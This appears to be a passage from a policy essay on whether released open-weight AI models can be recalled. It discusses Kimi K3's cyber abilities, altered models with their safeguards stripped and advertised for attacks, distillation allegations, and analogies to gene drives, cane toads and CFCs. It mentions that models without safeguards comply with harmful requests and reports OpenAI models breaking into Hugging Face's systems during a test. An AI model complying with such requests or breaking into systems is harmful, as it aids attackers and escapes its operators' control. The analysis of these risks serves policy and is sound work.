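Many altered models are probably too weak to add much danger, because a small model that never refuses can still easily give a wrong answer to a difficult chemistry question. Longpre and colleagues report that half of the models people downloaded from Hugging Face in 2025 had fewer than about 406 million weights, while gpt-oss-120b has nearly 300 times as many. The 406 million figure covers all models, and altered ones may be larger on average.

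Stokel-Walker writes that in September 2026 Anthropic tested Z.AI's GLM-5.3, one of the strongest open-weight models, and found that it could write working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, a version without safeguards complied with every harmful request. Tse and colleagues argue that the largest models take so much computing power and skill to run and fine-tune that the risk of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced groups. If they are right, lone amateurs are less of a concern, but well-resourced groups can also do the most damage. Only one such group has to alter a model, because it can then share the altered copy with everyone else.

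### What hosting sites remove

Hugging Face prohibits models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Its rules don't clearly cover models that merely lack safeguards, because such models have many uses. In early October 2026 the site removed an altered version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyberattacks. In November Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still offered another altered GLM-5.3 under a nearly identical name, without the reference to cyberattacks. Users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Other uploaders still openly advertised models for attacks, including one whose makers claimed to have tested it by generating ransomware. Hugging Face didn't explain why it had removed one model and left the others.

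A rule about what a model is designed for is hard to enforce if the main evidence is the model's description. An uploader can comply by changing the name, which leaves the weights just as dangerous. Sites could ban every model without safeguards, which would be simpler but would also remove the ones that security researchers use. They could instead test the strongest altered models for dangerous abilities, though with millions of models they would have to choose carefully which to test.

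GitHub makes a similar distinction for software. It told the Financial Times that it prohibits content that directly supports unlawful attacks but allows code that people could use to develop malware, because such code has educational value and benefits security overall.

Sites find it easier to act when the file attacks the person who downloads it. Hugging Face disabled the fake OpenAI model, and in November 2026 it disabled five others that contained a hidden program for taking control of Windows computers. These cases resemble an ordinary recall, because the victims would want to delete their copies if they knew what the files did. But people had downloaded the five models 2,428 times before Hugging Face acted, and Faisal reports that one copy was still available on another site, Ollama.

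Altered models could move between sites in the same way. The toolmaker told NPR that he is working to keep his software available if platforms start removing the models people make with it. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that offering models without safeguards to everyone on a popular site is a separate problem.

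## Kimi K3: capabilities that return without the original weights

Even if every copy of a dangerous model were deleted, including the altered ones, other models might still be able to do the same things. Kimi K3 shows how quickly another developer can come close to a model's abilities without having its weights. The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched K3 on July 16, 2026, five weeks after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had never published Fable 5's weights, yet K3 came close to it on many tests. K3 was much further behind the best American models at cyberattacks, the ability that had worried the US government.

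### How capable K3 is

K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, about 24 times as many as gpt-oss-120b. It uses only about 104 billion of them for each token, according to *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's description of the model.

*Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that K3 placed near the top of three independent rankings: third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests; second on a similar index from Vals AI; and first on a leaderboard for web design code. Moonshot said that K3 "still trails the most powerful proprietary models".

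In Moonshot AI's own comparison on SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming tasks, K3 scored 42 and Fable 5 scored 35. But the company acknowledges that Fable 5 fell back on a weaker model in 35% of the tasks, which may have lowered its score.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, describes two tests of K3. In ExploitBench, a model gets 41 known flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser and tries to turn each one into a working attack. K3 scored 32% and never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome. The best American models reached that outcome in an average of 20 of the 41 cases.

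The other test is a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a path for the attacker, so a well-run company would be harder to attack. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either test. The institutes tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, but the public versions have them on.

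Moonshot promised the weights by July 27 and has since published them. They take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to a Hugging Face user's post, *I researched the practical GPU specs for Kimi-K3*. That is about seven times the size of the four leaked LLaMA models combined, and far too much for a home computer. A server with eight Nvidia B300 chips seems to be enough to run K3, but Thunder Compute, a GPU rental company, writes that Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for a commercial service.

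### How a capability comes back

A rival can match an existing model by training its own from scratch. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* measures how far open models trail closed ones on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4. OpenAI released o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers, in September 2024, and four months later DeepSeek's R1 became the first really capable open model of that kind. R1 did not fully catch up, but DeepSeek built it without OpenAI's weights.

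Rivals can also learn from published methods. Moonshot has released a report on K3's design, and claims that the design makes training about 2.5 times as efficient as it was for Kimi K2. The report would still exist if K3 were deleted, and could help another developer build a similar model.

Reproducing an ability costs less as small models improve. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes an open model that has 36 billion weights and uses 4 billion at a time. It matched or beat models that use eight times as many. On two tests, one of scientific programming and one of difficult academic questions, the only comparable model to beat it had about 15 times as many weights in total. A small closed OpenAI model remained ahead on factual accuracy and on reasoning about long documents, so cheap models may recover skills sooner than detailed knowledge.

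A rival can also save time through distillation. Fortune (2026) reported that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate some of the early training data for its Inkling model. The coding company Cursor built one of its main products directly on K2.5. If Moonshot somehow deleted every copy of K2.5, Inkling would still have whatever it had learned from that data.

### Did Moonshot distil Claude?

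On July 22 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. According to The Straits Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*, he said the company had built a platform that switched quickly between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. The day before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said officials were finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. Neither man seems to have published the evidence.

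In February, Anthropic had more specifically accused Moonshot of using fraudulent accounts for more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude models, targeting abilities such as coding and computer control (Hamit, 2026, *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*). Fable 5 was released months later, so even if the accusation is true, it doesn't show that Moonshot copied Fable.

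K3 also sometimes claims to be Claude. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, found this in a significant share of its answers. This suggests that K3's training data included text from Claude. But people post Claude's answers online, so Moonshot might have collected some by accident. The claims also don't show which Claude model wrote the text.

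The timing makes it unlikely that Fable was the main source of K3's abilities. Fable 5 had been publicly available for only about 18 days when K3 launched, three in June before the government's order and 15 in July. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers in the last stage of training, since fine-tuning can be quick, but it had probably done most of the work on K3 already.

According to Uren, Dean Ball, who works for OpenAI, wrote that he didn't think distillation could explain away K3's performance. His view is notable because OpenAI also sells access to models that rivals might distil. SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted a researcher who argued that if distillation were enough, everyone could easily catch up with K3 by training on its answers. This is a good reason to doubt that distillation accounts for all of K3's performance, though it may still have helped.

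Moonshot had not publicly answered the accusation by July 23, according to Hamit. China's Commerce Ministry denied the accusations, saying they lacked any actual evidence and ignored how soon after the American models the Chinese ones had appeared. It added that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to the translation in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

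Publishing the weights didn't settle the dispute. NVIDIA, which also offers K3, lists the model's training data and Moonshot's collection method as undisclosed. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, by mid-October, the US had not responded to the allegations by adding any Chinese open-weight developer to the Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies.

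If Moonshot did distil Fable, some of Fable's abilities are now in files that Anthropic can't switch off. If it didn't, it reached a similar level through its own work, and better protection of Claude would not have prevented that. Zhou reports that Anthropic has limited access to its models' reasoning and banned tens of thousands of accounts to make distillation harder, and that it claims to have cut the amount of reasoning people can extract by 90–99%.

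The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation might also explain why K3 did so much worse on cyberattacks than on other tasks. Fable 5's safeguards block many cyber requests, so its answers would contain few attacks for K3 to learn from. But Moonshot may instead have trained K3 less on such tasks.

### How far open models lag behind

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The estimate is based on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The average gap was 8 points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The estimate dates from May, so it doesn't include K3. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put the gap at three months and about 7 points, so there was no sign that open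 models were catching up.

The UK AI Security Institute estimated in July that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber abilities, depending on what it measured (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). Uren writes that the institute compared Chinese models from mid-April with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, and that K3 appears to be a significant advance over those Chinese models.

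A lag in months can give a false impression of how close two models are. One way to calculate it is to take the date *D* when an open model came out and the earliest date *T* when any closed model had scored at least as high:

lag = *D* − *T*

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applied this method to the Artificial Analysis index in June. Z.AI's GLM-5.2 scored 51, a level that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But Fable 5 already scored 60. The lag of 3.4 months shows how old GLM-5.2's level of ability was when it came out. It can't be used to predict when an open model will reach 60, unless progress continues at a steady rate.

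The lag also varies by ability, which an average does not show. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly. Developers may tune their models for popular public tests, so the lag in ordinary use could be longer than the lag in test scores.

Cyber abilities may be returning faster than K3's results implied. In July K3 was the best open model that the two governments' institutes had tested, and it could not run code of its choice through any of the 41 browser flaws. In Anthropic's September test, GLM-5.3 had a 12% success rate with browser exploits, which suggests that open models had gained a weak version of that ability within two months, though the tests may not be comparable. Withholding a model therefore probably delays the spread of its abilities by months rather than years, which can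 still help if defenders use the time to fix their software.

### Does one more release matter?

If a similar model will soon be available anyway, releasing one more may add little risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) proposes a way to check. An assessor first considers what harm people could do without open models and how well existing defences would handle it, then looks for evidence of what open models add and how easily society could defend against it. The researchers found that, for several kinds of misuse, existing studies didn't provide enough evidence to answer these questions. NTIA, which also judges releases by the risk they add, recommended monitoring open models instead of restricting them immediately.

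This approach avoids blaming a model for giving out information that anyone could find with a search engine. But the result depends heavily on what the model is compared with. The best American models are better at cyberattacks than K3, so K3 adds nothing to what AI can do. It may still help criminals do more, because the American models have safeguards and providers who can ban them from using the models.

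A better comparison for K3 is GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open-weight model in June. UK AISI and CAISI found that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, and reached step 17 of the network attack on average, compared with step 11. The increase is real but much smaller than a comparison with no AI would suggest.

Increases like this can add up, as Bengio and colleagues warned. Three more releases that each gained six steps would be enough for open models to complete the 32-step attack. A regulator who asked only whether each model was much more dangerous than the last might allow all three. Comparing each new model with a fixed baseline, such as the open models of June 2026, would show the total increase.

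The "it's already out there" argument also fails for the first open model with a new ability, because people who make it assume that the marginal risk is small. If only one open model can give serious help with a biological weapon, nearly all of that risk is marginal. Kapoor and colleagues' method can handle this case because it doesn't depend on that assumption.

The comparison is also awkward because nobody can recall the models in the baseline. Suppose five open models share a dangerous ability. Deleting any one would leave the ability available, so each developer can truthfully say that its model adds no risk beyond that of the other four, even though the five together create all of the risk. Each release also becomes part of the baseline for the next, so one mistaken release makes later ones look safer for as long as the files exist.

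A single developer can't do much about this. If Moonshot had kept K3's weights private, another company would probably have released a similar model within months. This is a better reason for rules that cover every developer of models with a particular dangerous ability than for restricting one company. Such rules would need at least American and Chinese support. Until they exist, a developer who says that withholding its model would only delay the risk may well be right.

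### The case for openness

In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The companies acknowledged "real and distinct risks", but argued that open models let more people find and fix vulnerabilities, and that defenders need models comparable to the ones attackers have.

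In July, for example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but this meant showing them real attack commands, and their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then turned to GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own hardware. Uren reports that the model helped the company work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, without sending sensitive data to another company.

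This is good evidence that open models can help defenders, though it is only one case. Closed developers could partly solve the problem by giving approved investigators access to models with fewer safeguards, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5. But approval takes time that a company under attack may not have, and the company's data would still go to someone else's servers. The case also suggests that defenders don't always need the most capable model, since GLM-5.2 was well behind the models that carried out the attack.

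Anthropic did not sign the letter. Days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disagreed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, and wrote that the opposite was "at least as likely". The company supports open models without dangerous capabilities, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, which points out that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If the industry is right, Anthropic's position would rule out many of the best open models fairly soon.

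Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, which compete with open ones, and NVIDIA sells chips to people who run either kind. These interests are a reason to check both sides' arguments carefully, but they don't show that either side is wrong.

Astral Codex Ten favours waiting before campaigning for a ban. Its author expects closed models to reach any dangerous level about six months before open ones, which gives some warning, and expects the first serious but limited disaster to make governments act. A campaign before then would probably fail and use up political support. The author also thinks open weights could protect people from depending on a few companies for something they can't live without.

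This is a reasonable view of politics, but it doesn't fully deal with irreversibility. A ban after the first disaster would stop later releases, but the models used to cause the disaster would stay in circulation. So waiting is fairly safe only if the world could tolerate those models staying available permanently. That seems likely for ordinary hacking, since people can fix the software. It is less likely for biological weapons, and the author concedes that AI might improve so quickly that no small attack happens in time to serve as a warning.

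Hedlin argues that the US should develop safer open models instead of leaving them to China. A good American model could attract ordinary users who would otherwise choose a less safe one, but it would do little about people who want a less safe model.

### Running costs and obsolescence

Many physical products that a recall misses are eventually scrapped anyway. Open models might similarly fall out of use if they become too expensive to run or too old to be worth using.

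K3 is expensive. Few people own a suitable server, so most users probably reach it through hosting companies, and a handful of these companies could cut off a large share of its users. Even Moonshot ran short of computing power and had to stop accepting new users within days of the launch, according to The Insider. Fortune reported that K3 cost $15 per million output tokens, compared with $4.40 for GLM-5.2 and $0.87 for DeepSeek V4, so people who don't need K3's extra ability have a good reason to use something cheaper.

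But a criminal doesn't need to run a commercial service. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) gives K3's price as $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At those prices, an attempt at the simulated network attack that used the full limit of 100 million tokens would cost between $300 and $1,500. At a rate of one success in ten attempts, each successful attack would cost at most about $15,000 on average. A company that hosts K3 could notice and ban the attacker, so a cautious attacker might prefer a private copy, even a slow one. *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware*, another Hugging Face user's post, proposes running K3 on older servers with ordinary memory, which is possible in principle because the model uses only a small part of its weights at a time.

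These costs will probably fall as computers improve and smaller models gain the same capabilities. High running costs delay misuse and limit who is capable of it, but these effects are strongest in the first months after a release and weaken after that. A car recall, by contrast, becomes more effective over time because its completion rate rises as the campaign goes on.

K3 will probably lose most of its users as it becomes obsolete, much as LLaMA did. But people usually abandon a model for a better one, so use of K3 could fall to almost nothing while the danger from open models as a whole increases.

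Whether an old model's abilities remain dangerous depends on the target. An attack on a browser stops working once the computer's owner installs the fix, but instructions for making a nerve agent will work as well in ten years as they do today.

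## Gene drives, invasive species and CFCs: releases that spread or persist

People released organisms and chemicals that nobody could retrieve long before anyone published the weights of an AI model. In 1935 scientists working for Queensland's sugar industry released cane toads, which have since spread across more than a million square kilometres of Australia. Refrigerators, foams and spray cans released chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for decades, and much of the gas is still in the air. No one has yet released a gene drive, which spreads a genetic change through a wild population, but researchers have already been testing ways to stop one.

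### How a gene drive spreads

A mosquito has two copies of most genes and passes one at random to each offspring. If one copy carries a modification, about half of the offspring inherit it. A modification that neither helps nor harms the mosquitoes therefore stays roughly as common as it was at the start.

A gene drive raises the share of offspring that inherit it above half. The usual design contains instructions for Cas9, an enzyme that cuts DNA, and for a guide molecule that directs the enzyme to one place in the genome. In the cells that become eggs or sperm, Cas9 cuts the matching position on the chromosome that lacks the drive. The cell often repairs the cut using the other chromosome as a template, which copies the drive into the gap. Nearly every egg or sperm then carries the drive.

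If the copying succeeds with probability *P*, the share of offspring that inherit the drive from a parent with one copy is (1 + *P*)/2. When *P* is 90%, 95% of offspring inherit it. When the copying fails, the repair usually leaves a small mutation at the cut, so Cas9 no longer recognises the site and that chromosome becomes resistant to the drive.

Suppose that mosquitoes with two copies of a drive make up 1% of a large population that mates at random. *P* is 90%, and the drive has no effect on survival or fertility:

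| Generation | Share of gene copies with the drive |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 1.9% |
| 3 | 6.6% |
| 5 | 22% |
| 7 | 56% |
| 10 | 90% |

An ordinary gene would still be at 1%. The drive levels off near 90% because almost all the remaining copies have become resistant.

Most real drives probably harm their carriers somewhat. If carriers reproduce at a fraction *f* of the normal rate, a rare drive becomes more common as long as *f*(1 + *P*) > 1, which is the same kind of threshold as the one for leaked copies of LLaMA. With *P* at 90%, the drive can spread even if its carriers have up to about 47% fewer offspring than normal, which is how a drive can push a population towards extinction.

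### How few animals can start an invasion

Some scientists had hoped that resistance would stop an escaped drive. *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive* (Noble, Adlam and colleagues, 2018) tested this with simulations in which chance could wipe out a drive while it was still rare. The basic model had 500 animals and a drive that reduced reproduction by 10%. The simulations mostly used a *P* of 50%, towards the low end of laboratory measurements.

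In the basic model, releasing 10 animals nearly guaranteed an invasion. The drive typically reached about 35% of gene copies before resistance overtook it. Malaria mosquitoes need a larger release because each mating produces many surviving offspring, which makes chance matter more. Noble and colleagues estimated that seven mosquitoes count for about as much as one animal in the model, so the equivalent release would be around 70 mosquitoes.

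They also split the animals into five populations of 100 and released 15 carriers into one of them. An average of one migrant every two generations was enough to make the drive almost certain to invade another population. A drive tested on an island might therefore spread beyond it if boats occasionally carry animals away.

A gene drive that dies out can still permanently change a population. In the simulations, the original gene did not come back when the drive disappeared. The average release irreversibly altered most of the population, either through the drive itself or through the resistant mutations it created.

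These results come from a model that leaves out most local ecology, and they apply only to drives that alter a population. A drive meant to suppress a population might eliminate its hosts before any migrated. Noble and colleagues thought that most laboratory drives were unlikely to cause ecological changes. They worried more that an accidental release would turn the public against a technology that could save millions of lives from diseases such as malaria.

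### Releasing something else to stop it

Since nobody could catch every mosquito that carried a drive, researchers have tried releasing other insects to disable it. One kind of "anti-drive" mosquito makes a protein that blocks Cas9. The drive remains, but only about half of the offspring inherit it.

Taxiarchi, Beaghton and colleagues (2021), in *A genetically encoded anti-CRISPR protein constrains gene drive spread*, tested an anti-drive against a gene drive that makes females with two copies sterile. They started four cages with 600 mosquitoes each, half of which carried the drive. In two cages, a fifth of the mosquitoes were anti-drive males. The populations without these males died out after 6 and 11 generations. Both populations with them were still alive when the experiment ended at generation 16, though they produced only 27% and 43% as many eggs as in the first generation. The anti-drive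 did not remove the drive, which about 87% of the mosquitoes still carried from generation 3 onwards.

A healthier anti-drive strain did better. D'Amato, Taxiarchi and colleagues (2024), in *Anti-CRISPR Anopheles mosquitoes inhibit gene drive spread under challenging behavioural conditions*, used larger cages with mosquitoes of mixed ages and released anti-drive males repeatedly. The drive had disappeared from a medium-sized cage by day 180, but in a large cage it persisted in between 5% and 20% of mosquitoes. Populations without the anti-drive collapsed in both sizes of cage. These results are encouraging, but there was only one treated cage of each size, and repeated releases would be much harder across a continent than indoors.

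Another approach uses the drive's own Cas9 to disable or remove the drive. Xu, Bulger and colleagues built two kinds of genetic element that do this in fruit flies (*Active Genetic Neutralizing Elements for Halting or Deleting Gene Drives*, 2020). One makes Cas9 cut and disable the Cas9 gene, while the other makes Cas9 cut out the whole drive and then inserts itself in the drive's place. Both can copy themselves as long as a working drive supplies the enzyme, so they spread where the drive has spread and revert to ordinary inheritance once the drive is gone.

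The disabling element inactivated Cas9 in about 99% of offspring and spread to every fly in cage trials, leaving an inactive drive in the genome. The replacing element could remove the drive completely from caged populations, but sometimes damaged the chromosome. The disabling element also altered some chromosomes unexpectedly, and 10 of the 17 that the researchers tested carried mutations that killed males. Anti-drives that only block Cas9 avoid further cutting and haven't been linked to such damage, according to *Genetic Approaches for Controlling CRISPR-based Autonomous Homing Gene Drives*.

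None of these countermeasures recalls a released gene drive. Where the anti-drive replaced the original drive, more than 90% of the mosquitoes ended up carrying the anti-drive. *Can a Population Targeted by a CRISPR-Based Homing Gene Drive Be Rescued?* points out that releasing insects with a resistant version of the target gene would likewise end in a fully resistant population. This method might also barely work against a drive that does its carriers little harm. *Adequacy and sufficiency evaluation of existing EFSA guidelines*, a review of European rules on modified insects, notes that a reversal drive may not fully repair the ecological effects of the first drive. An anti-drive that works against every Cas9-based drive could also disable one that a neighbouring country wanted to keep.

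### Drives that run out, and trials that start without one

A gene drive that can't spread indefinitely is probably safer to release. *Reflection on the Challenges, Accomplishments, and New Frontiers of Gene Drives* describes several such designs. A split drive has its parts at separate places in the genome, so many offspring inherit only some of them and the drive stops working. A daisy drive is a chain in which the first element copies the second, the second copies the third, and so on. Nothing copies the first element, so it should gradually become rarer, followed by the second and then the rest.

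Other drives spread only above a certain frequency. In *Performance analysis of novel toxin-antidote CRISPR gene drive systems*, Champer, Kim and colleagues (2020) examined such drives, which could take over a target population but die out where only a few migrants arrive. They are also easier to remove, because releasing enough wild mosquitoes could push the drive's frequency back below the threshold. However, all these designs need larger or repeated releases, which cost more.

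Testing in phases gives researchers another chance to stop. World Health Organization guidelines recommend starting with single-generation experiments, then small cages, then large ones. Imperial College London's *Mosquito modification programme aiming to eliminate malaria receives US$15m* describes a plan to put an antimalarial modification in one mosquito strain and a gene drive in another. The team would first release only the antimalarial strain. If something went wrong, the modification should die out naturally, and the team would never release the gene drive strain.

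This design has advanced as far as laboratory tests in Africa. *Gene-drive-capable mosquitoes suppress patient-derived malaria in Tanzania* (2026) reports that a modified local strain blocked malaria parasites taken from infected children. The strain passes its modification to more than half of its offspring only when a second strain supplies Cas9.

Nobody has yet released gene-drive mosquitoes into the wild, according to UA.News' *African countries seek to decide the fate of gene drive themselves*. Imperial thought the first field trials, using mosquitoes without a gene drive, could start in early 2027. Nation.Africa's *‘Gene drive mosquitoes’ set for 2029 release to fight malaria* reports that Tanzanian scientists plan a gene-drive trial by 2029. The research consortium Target Malaria hopes to hold one by 2030, according to its *Common questions about gene drive, answered* (2026).

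On August 11, 2025, Target Malaria released 16,000 modified mosquitoes in Burkina Faso. They produced mostly male offspring and had no gene drive, and the project had its biosafety, environmental and community approvals, according to Think Global Health's *As malaria spreads Africa needs data on gene edited mosquitos*. The authorities suspended the project that month anyway and later ended it. The Independent (Uganda) reported that the government sent a team to spray insecticide in the release area and kill the insects left in the laboratory. This was close to a real recall, and it was feasible because the release was small and recent, and any mosquitoes that survived the spraying had no drive to spread the modification.

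### Rats on South Georgia and toads in Australia

Invasive species are hard to remove because they breed, and some conservationists have considered using gene drives to eliminate them. New Zealand announced in 2016 that it would eliminate its rats, possums and stoats by 2050. Esvelt and Gemmell (2017), in *Conservation demands safe gene drive*, warned that self-propagating drives could spread by accident beyond the places where people meant to use them. A drive aimed at New Zealand's possums, for example, could reach Australia, where possums are native and the law protects them.

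The largest successes have used poison and traps. Sealers and whalers brought rats to South Georgia, an island in the South Atlantic, where the rats ate the eggs and chicks of seabirds. Between 2011 and 2015 the South Georgia Heritage Trust dropped roughly 300 tonnes of poisoned bait from helicopters over about 1,000 square kilometres. The campaign cost around £10 million. In 2018, after searching with trained dogs and thousands of devices that record tooth marks, the trust declared the island free of rodents.

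The eradication depended on isolation rather than early detection, since the rats had been on the island for some two centuries. The ocean kept new rats out, and glaciers that rats couldn't cross divided the island into sections. The team could therefore clear one section and return two years later for the next without finding the first reinfested. The glaciers were retreating, so this would not have worked indefinitely.

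England removed its coypu, large South American rodents that had escaped from fur farms. A team of about two dozen trappers worked in East Anglia from 1981 to 1989, at a cost of roughly £2.5 million. Catching the last animal would end the trappers' jobs, so the government promised them a large bonus for finishing, which would shrink if they took too long.

Scientists brought about a hundred cane toads from Hawaii to Australia, bred them, and released the young to eat beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The toads ate very few of the beetles. Walter Froggatt, a retired entomologist, warned that they could become a pest, and the federal government briefly banned further releases before lifting the ban in 1936. A female can lay up to about 30,000 eggs at once, and the toads' poison kills many of the native predators that try to eat them. The toads reached Western Australia in 2009.

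| | South Georgia rats | English coypu | Australian cane toads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | about 1,000 km² | the wetlands of East Anglia | over 1 million km² |
| Campaign | 2011–2015 | 1981–1989 | local control only |
| Cost | about £10 million | about £2.5 million | no known method at any price |
| Result | eradicated | eradicated | still spreading |

Toads can sometimes be removed. In 2010 people found a breeding population in an industrial part of southern Sydney, hundreds of kilometres from the main invasion. Some toads had probably travelled there with freight. Local teams removed the population within a few years. It had been noticed early, and no other toads were close enough to replace the ones they caught.

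### CFCs: waiting for the stock to decay

Nobody can collect CFCs once they have mixed into the air, though they don't reproduce as living things do. High in the atmosphere, sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, dealt with this by ending production. Rich countries stopped making nearly all CFCs by 1996 and developing countries by 2010.

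This was a withdrawal, not a recall. It left the CFCs in existing refrigerators and insulating foam where they were, and those continued to leak. It works because the gas decays. CFC-11, which manufacturers used to make foam, lasts about 52 years in the atmosphere on average. If all emissions stopped, the share remaining after *t* years would be

*e*^(−*t*/52),

or about 83% after 10 years, 38% after 50 and 15% after 100. The actual decline has been slower because of the leaks. The concentration peaked in the early 1990s and had fallen by only about a fifth 30 years later, compared with more than 40% if emissions had stopped completely.

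Scientists can also use the formula to detect cheating, because they know roughly how fast the concentration of CFC-11 should fall. In 2018 researchers led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that emissions had risen by around 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%. Leaks from old foam couldn't easily explain the increase, so they concluded that someone was probably producing CFC-11 again.

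Measurements at remote stations showed that the source was most likely in eastern Asia. Stations in South Korea and Japan recorded spikes when the wind came from certain directions. In 2019 a team led by Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol used these data and weather models run backwards to trace 40–60% of the global increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Investigators from an environmental group had meanwhile found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11. Chinese authorities tightened enforcement, and by 2019 global emissions had dropped back to about their earlier level.

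The extra gas from those years is still in the air, though it will decay with the rest. The stations could not trace all of the increase, partly because some possible sources were too far away to detect.

### How weights compare

| | Gene drive | Cane toads | CFC-11 | Released weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How it multiplies | breeding, with biased inheritance | breeding | factories make more | people copy the file |
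| Natural decay | sometimes, through resistance or loss of hosts | little while the habitat lasts | about 52 years on average | none |
| Detection | trapping and DNA tests | searches and traps | air samples from anywhere | public copies only |
| Counter-release | works in some cages | none that works widely | none | none that changes existing copies |
| Who wants to keep it | health programmes, if it works | almost nobody | a few manufacturers | many ordinary users and some criminals |

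Released model weights appear less likely to decay and harder to detect than gene drives, invasive species or CFCs. Ending CFC production was enough because the existing stock shrinks on its own, but copied files do not wear out. A model on a private computer also emits nothing that a distant station could measure, as it could a gas. A regulator can check a file's cryptographic hash only after getting access to the file.

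Released weights also have no counterpart to Xu and colleagues' genetic elements, which use a gene drive's own enzyme to find it. The closest equivalent would be a computer worm that searched for copies of the weights and deleted them. It would have to break into a great many computers and would still miss any copy stored offline.

Files do not spread unaided, which makes the comparison with living things misleading in one important way. Two toads can found a population without anyone's help, but each new copy of a file needs a person, or software that a person has set up. Takedowns and falling demand can therefore slow the spread of weights, though they would not slow the spread of toads.

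People can send a file to another continent in minutes, so a public model has none of the isolation that saved South Georgia. The closest equivalent to Sydney's toads would be a leak that reached only a few known people and that the developer noticed immediately. Microsoft withdrew WizardLM 2 within hours, but people had already copied it.

A second difference is that toads and CFCs do damage just by being in the environment. A native predator that bites a toad may die, and CFCs reach the ozone layer whatever their owner intended. Model weights on a disk harm nobody until someone uses them to cause harm, so the number of copies is a poor measure of the danger.

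People also value model weights, while hardly anyone would miss invasive toads. CFCs were useful, but their users mostly wanted refrigeration and insulation, and they switched when other chemicals could provide them. People who want a model's dangerous ability have no reason to switch to a safer model.

Gene drives against malaria are the closest parallel here because their persistence is part of their appeal. Malaria killed about 610,000 people in 2024, and health programmes have to keep paying for new nets, spraying and drugs. A drive that worked would persist without this repeated spending. Some users of open-weight models also value permanence, because no company or government can switch off their copy as Anthropic switched off Fable 5.

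## Deep Ignorance: limits built in before release

Gene-drive researchers have designed drives that die out by themselves, because nobody could collect the insects after release. The developer of an open-weight model can't make its files stop working after a time, but may be able to leave a dangerous ability out of the model before releasing it. Unlike a later fix, this limit would carry over to every copy and derivative unless someone put the ability back.

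How much this helps depends on the model's tamper resistance, the effort needed to restore a harmful ability or remove a safeguard by changing the weights. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. The practical aim is to make that fine-tuning too burdensome for most people.

### Training a model that never read the material

Developers add most safeguards late in training, after a model has learned most of what it knows from a huge amount of text. They train the model to refuse dangerous questions, but the knowledge is still in the weights, so a little more training can bring it back out. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead tried removing knowledge of dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and harmful applications, from the training text.

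The team trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One was trained on all the text and the others on filtered versions, with some documents repeated to reach the same total. The models had the same design, so differences in their knowledge of biology should come from the missing documents.

The full filter worked in two stages. First, a program searched every document for words from a blocklist, such as "pathogen". More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of these words and stayed in. A small AI classifier then read the rest and removed those that seemed too close to the dangerous subject. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed everything the word search had flagged, which was 8–9% of all documents and must have included many harmless ones.

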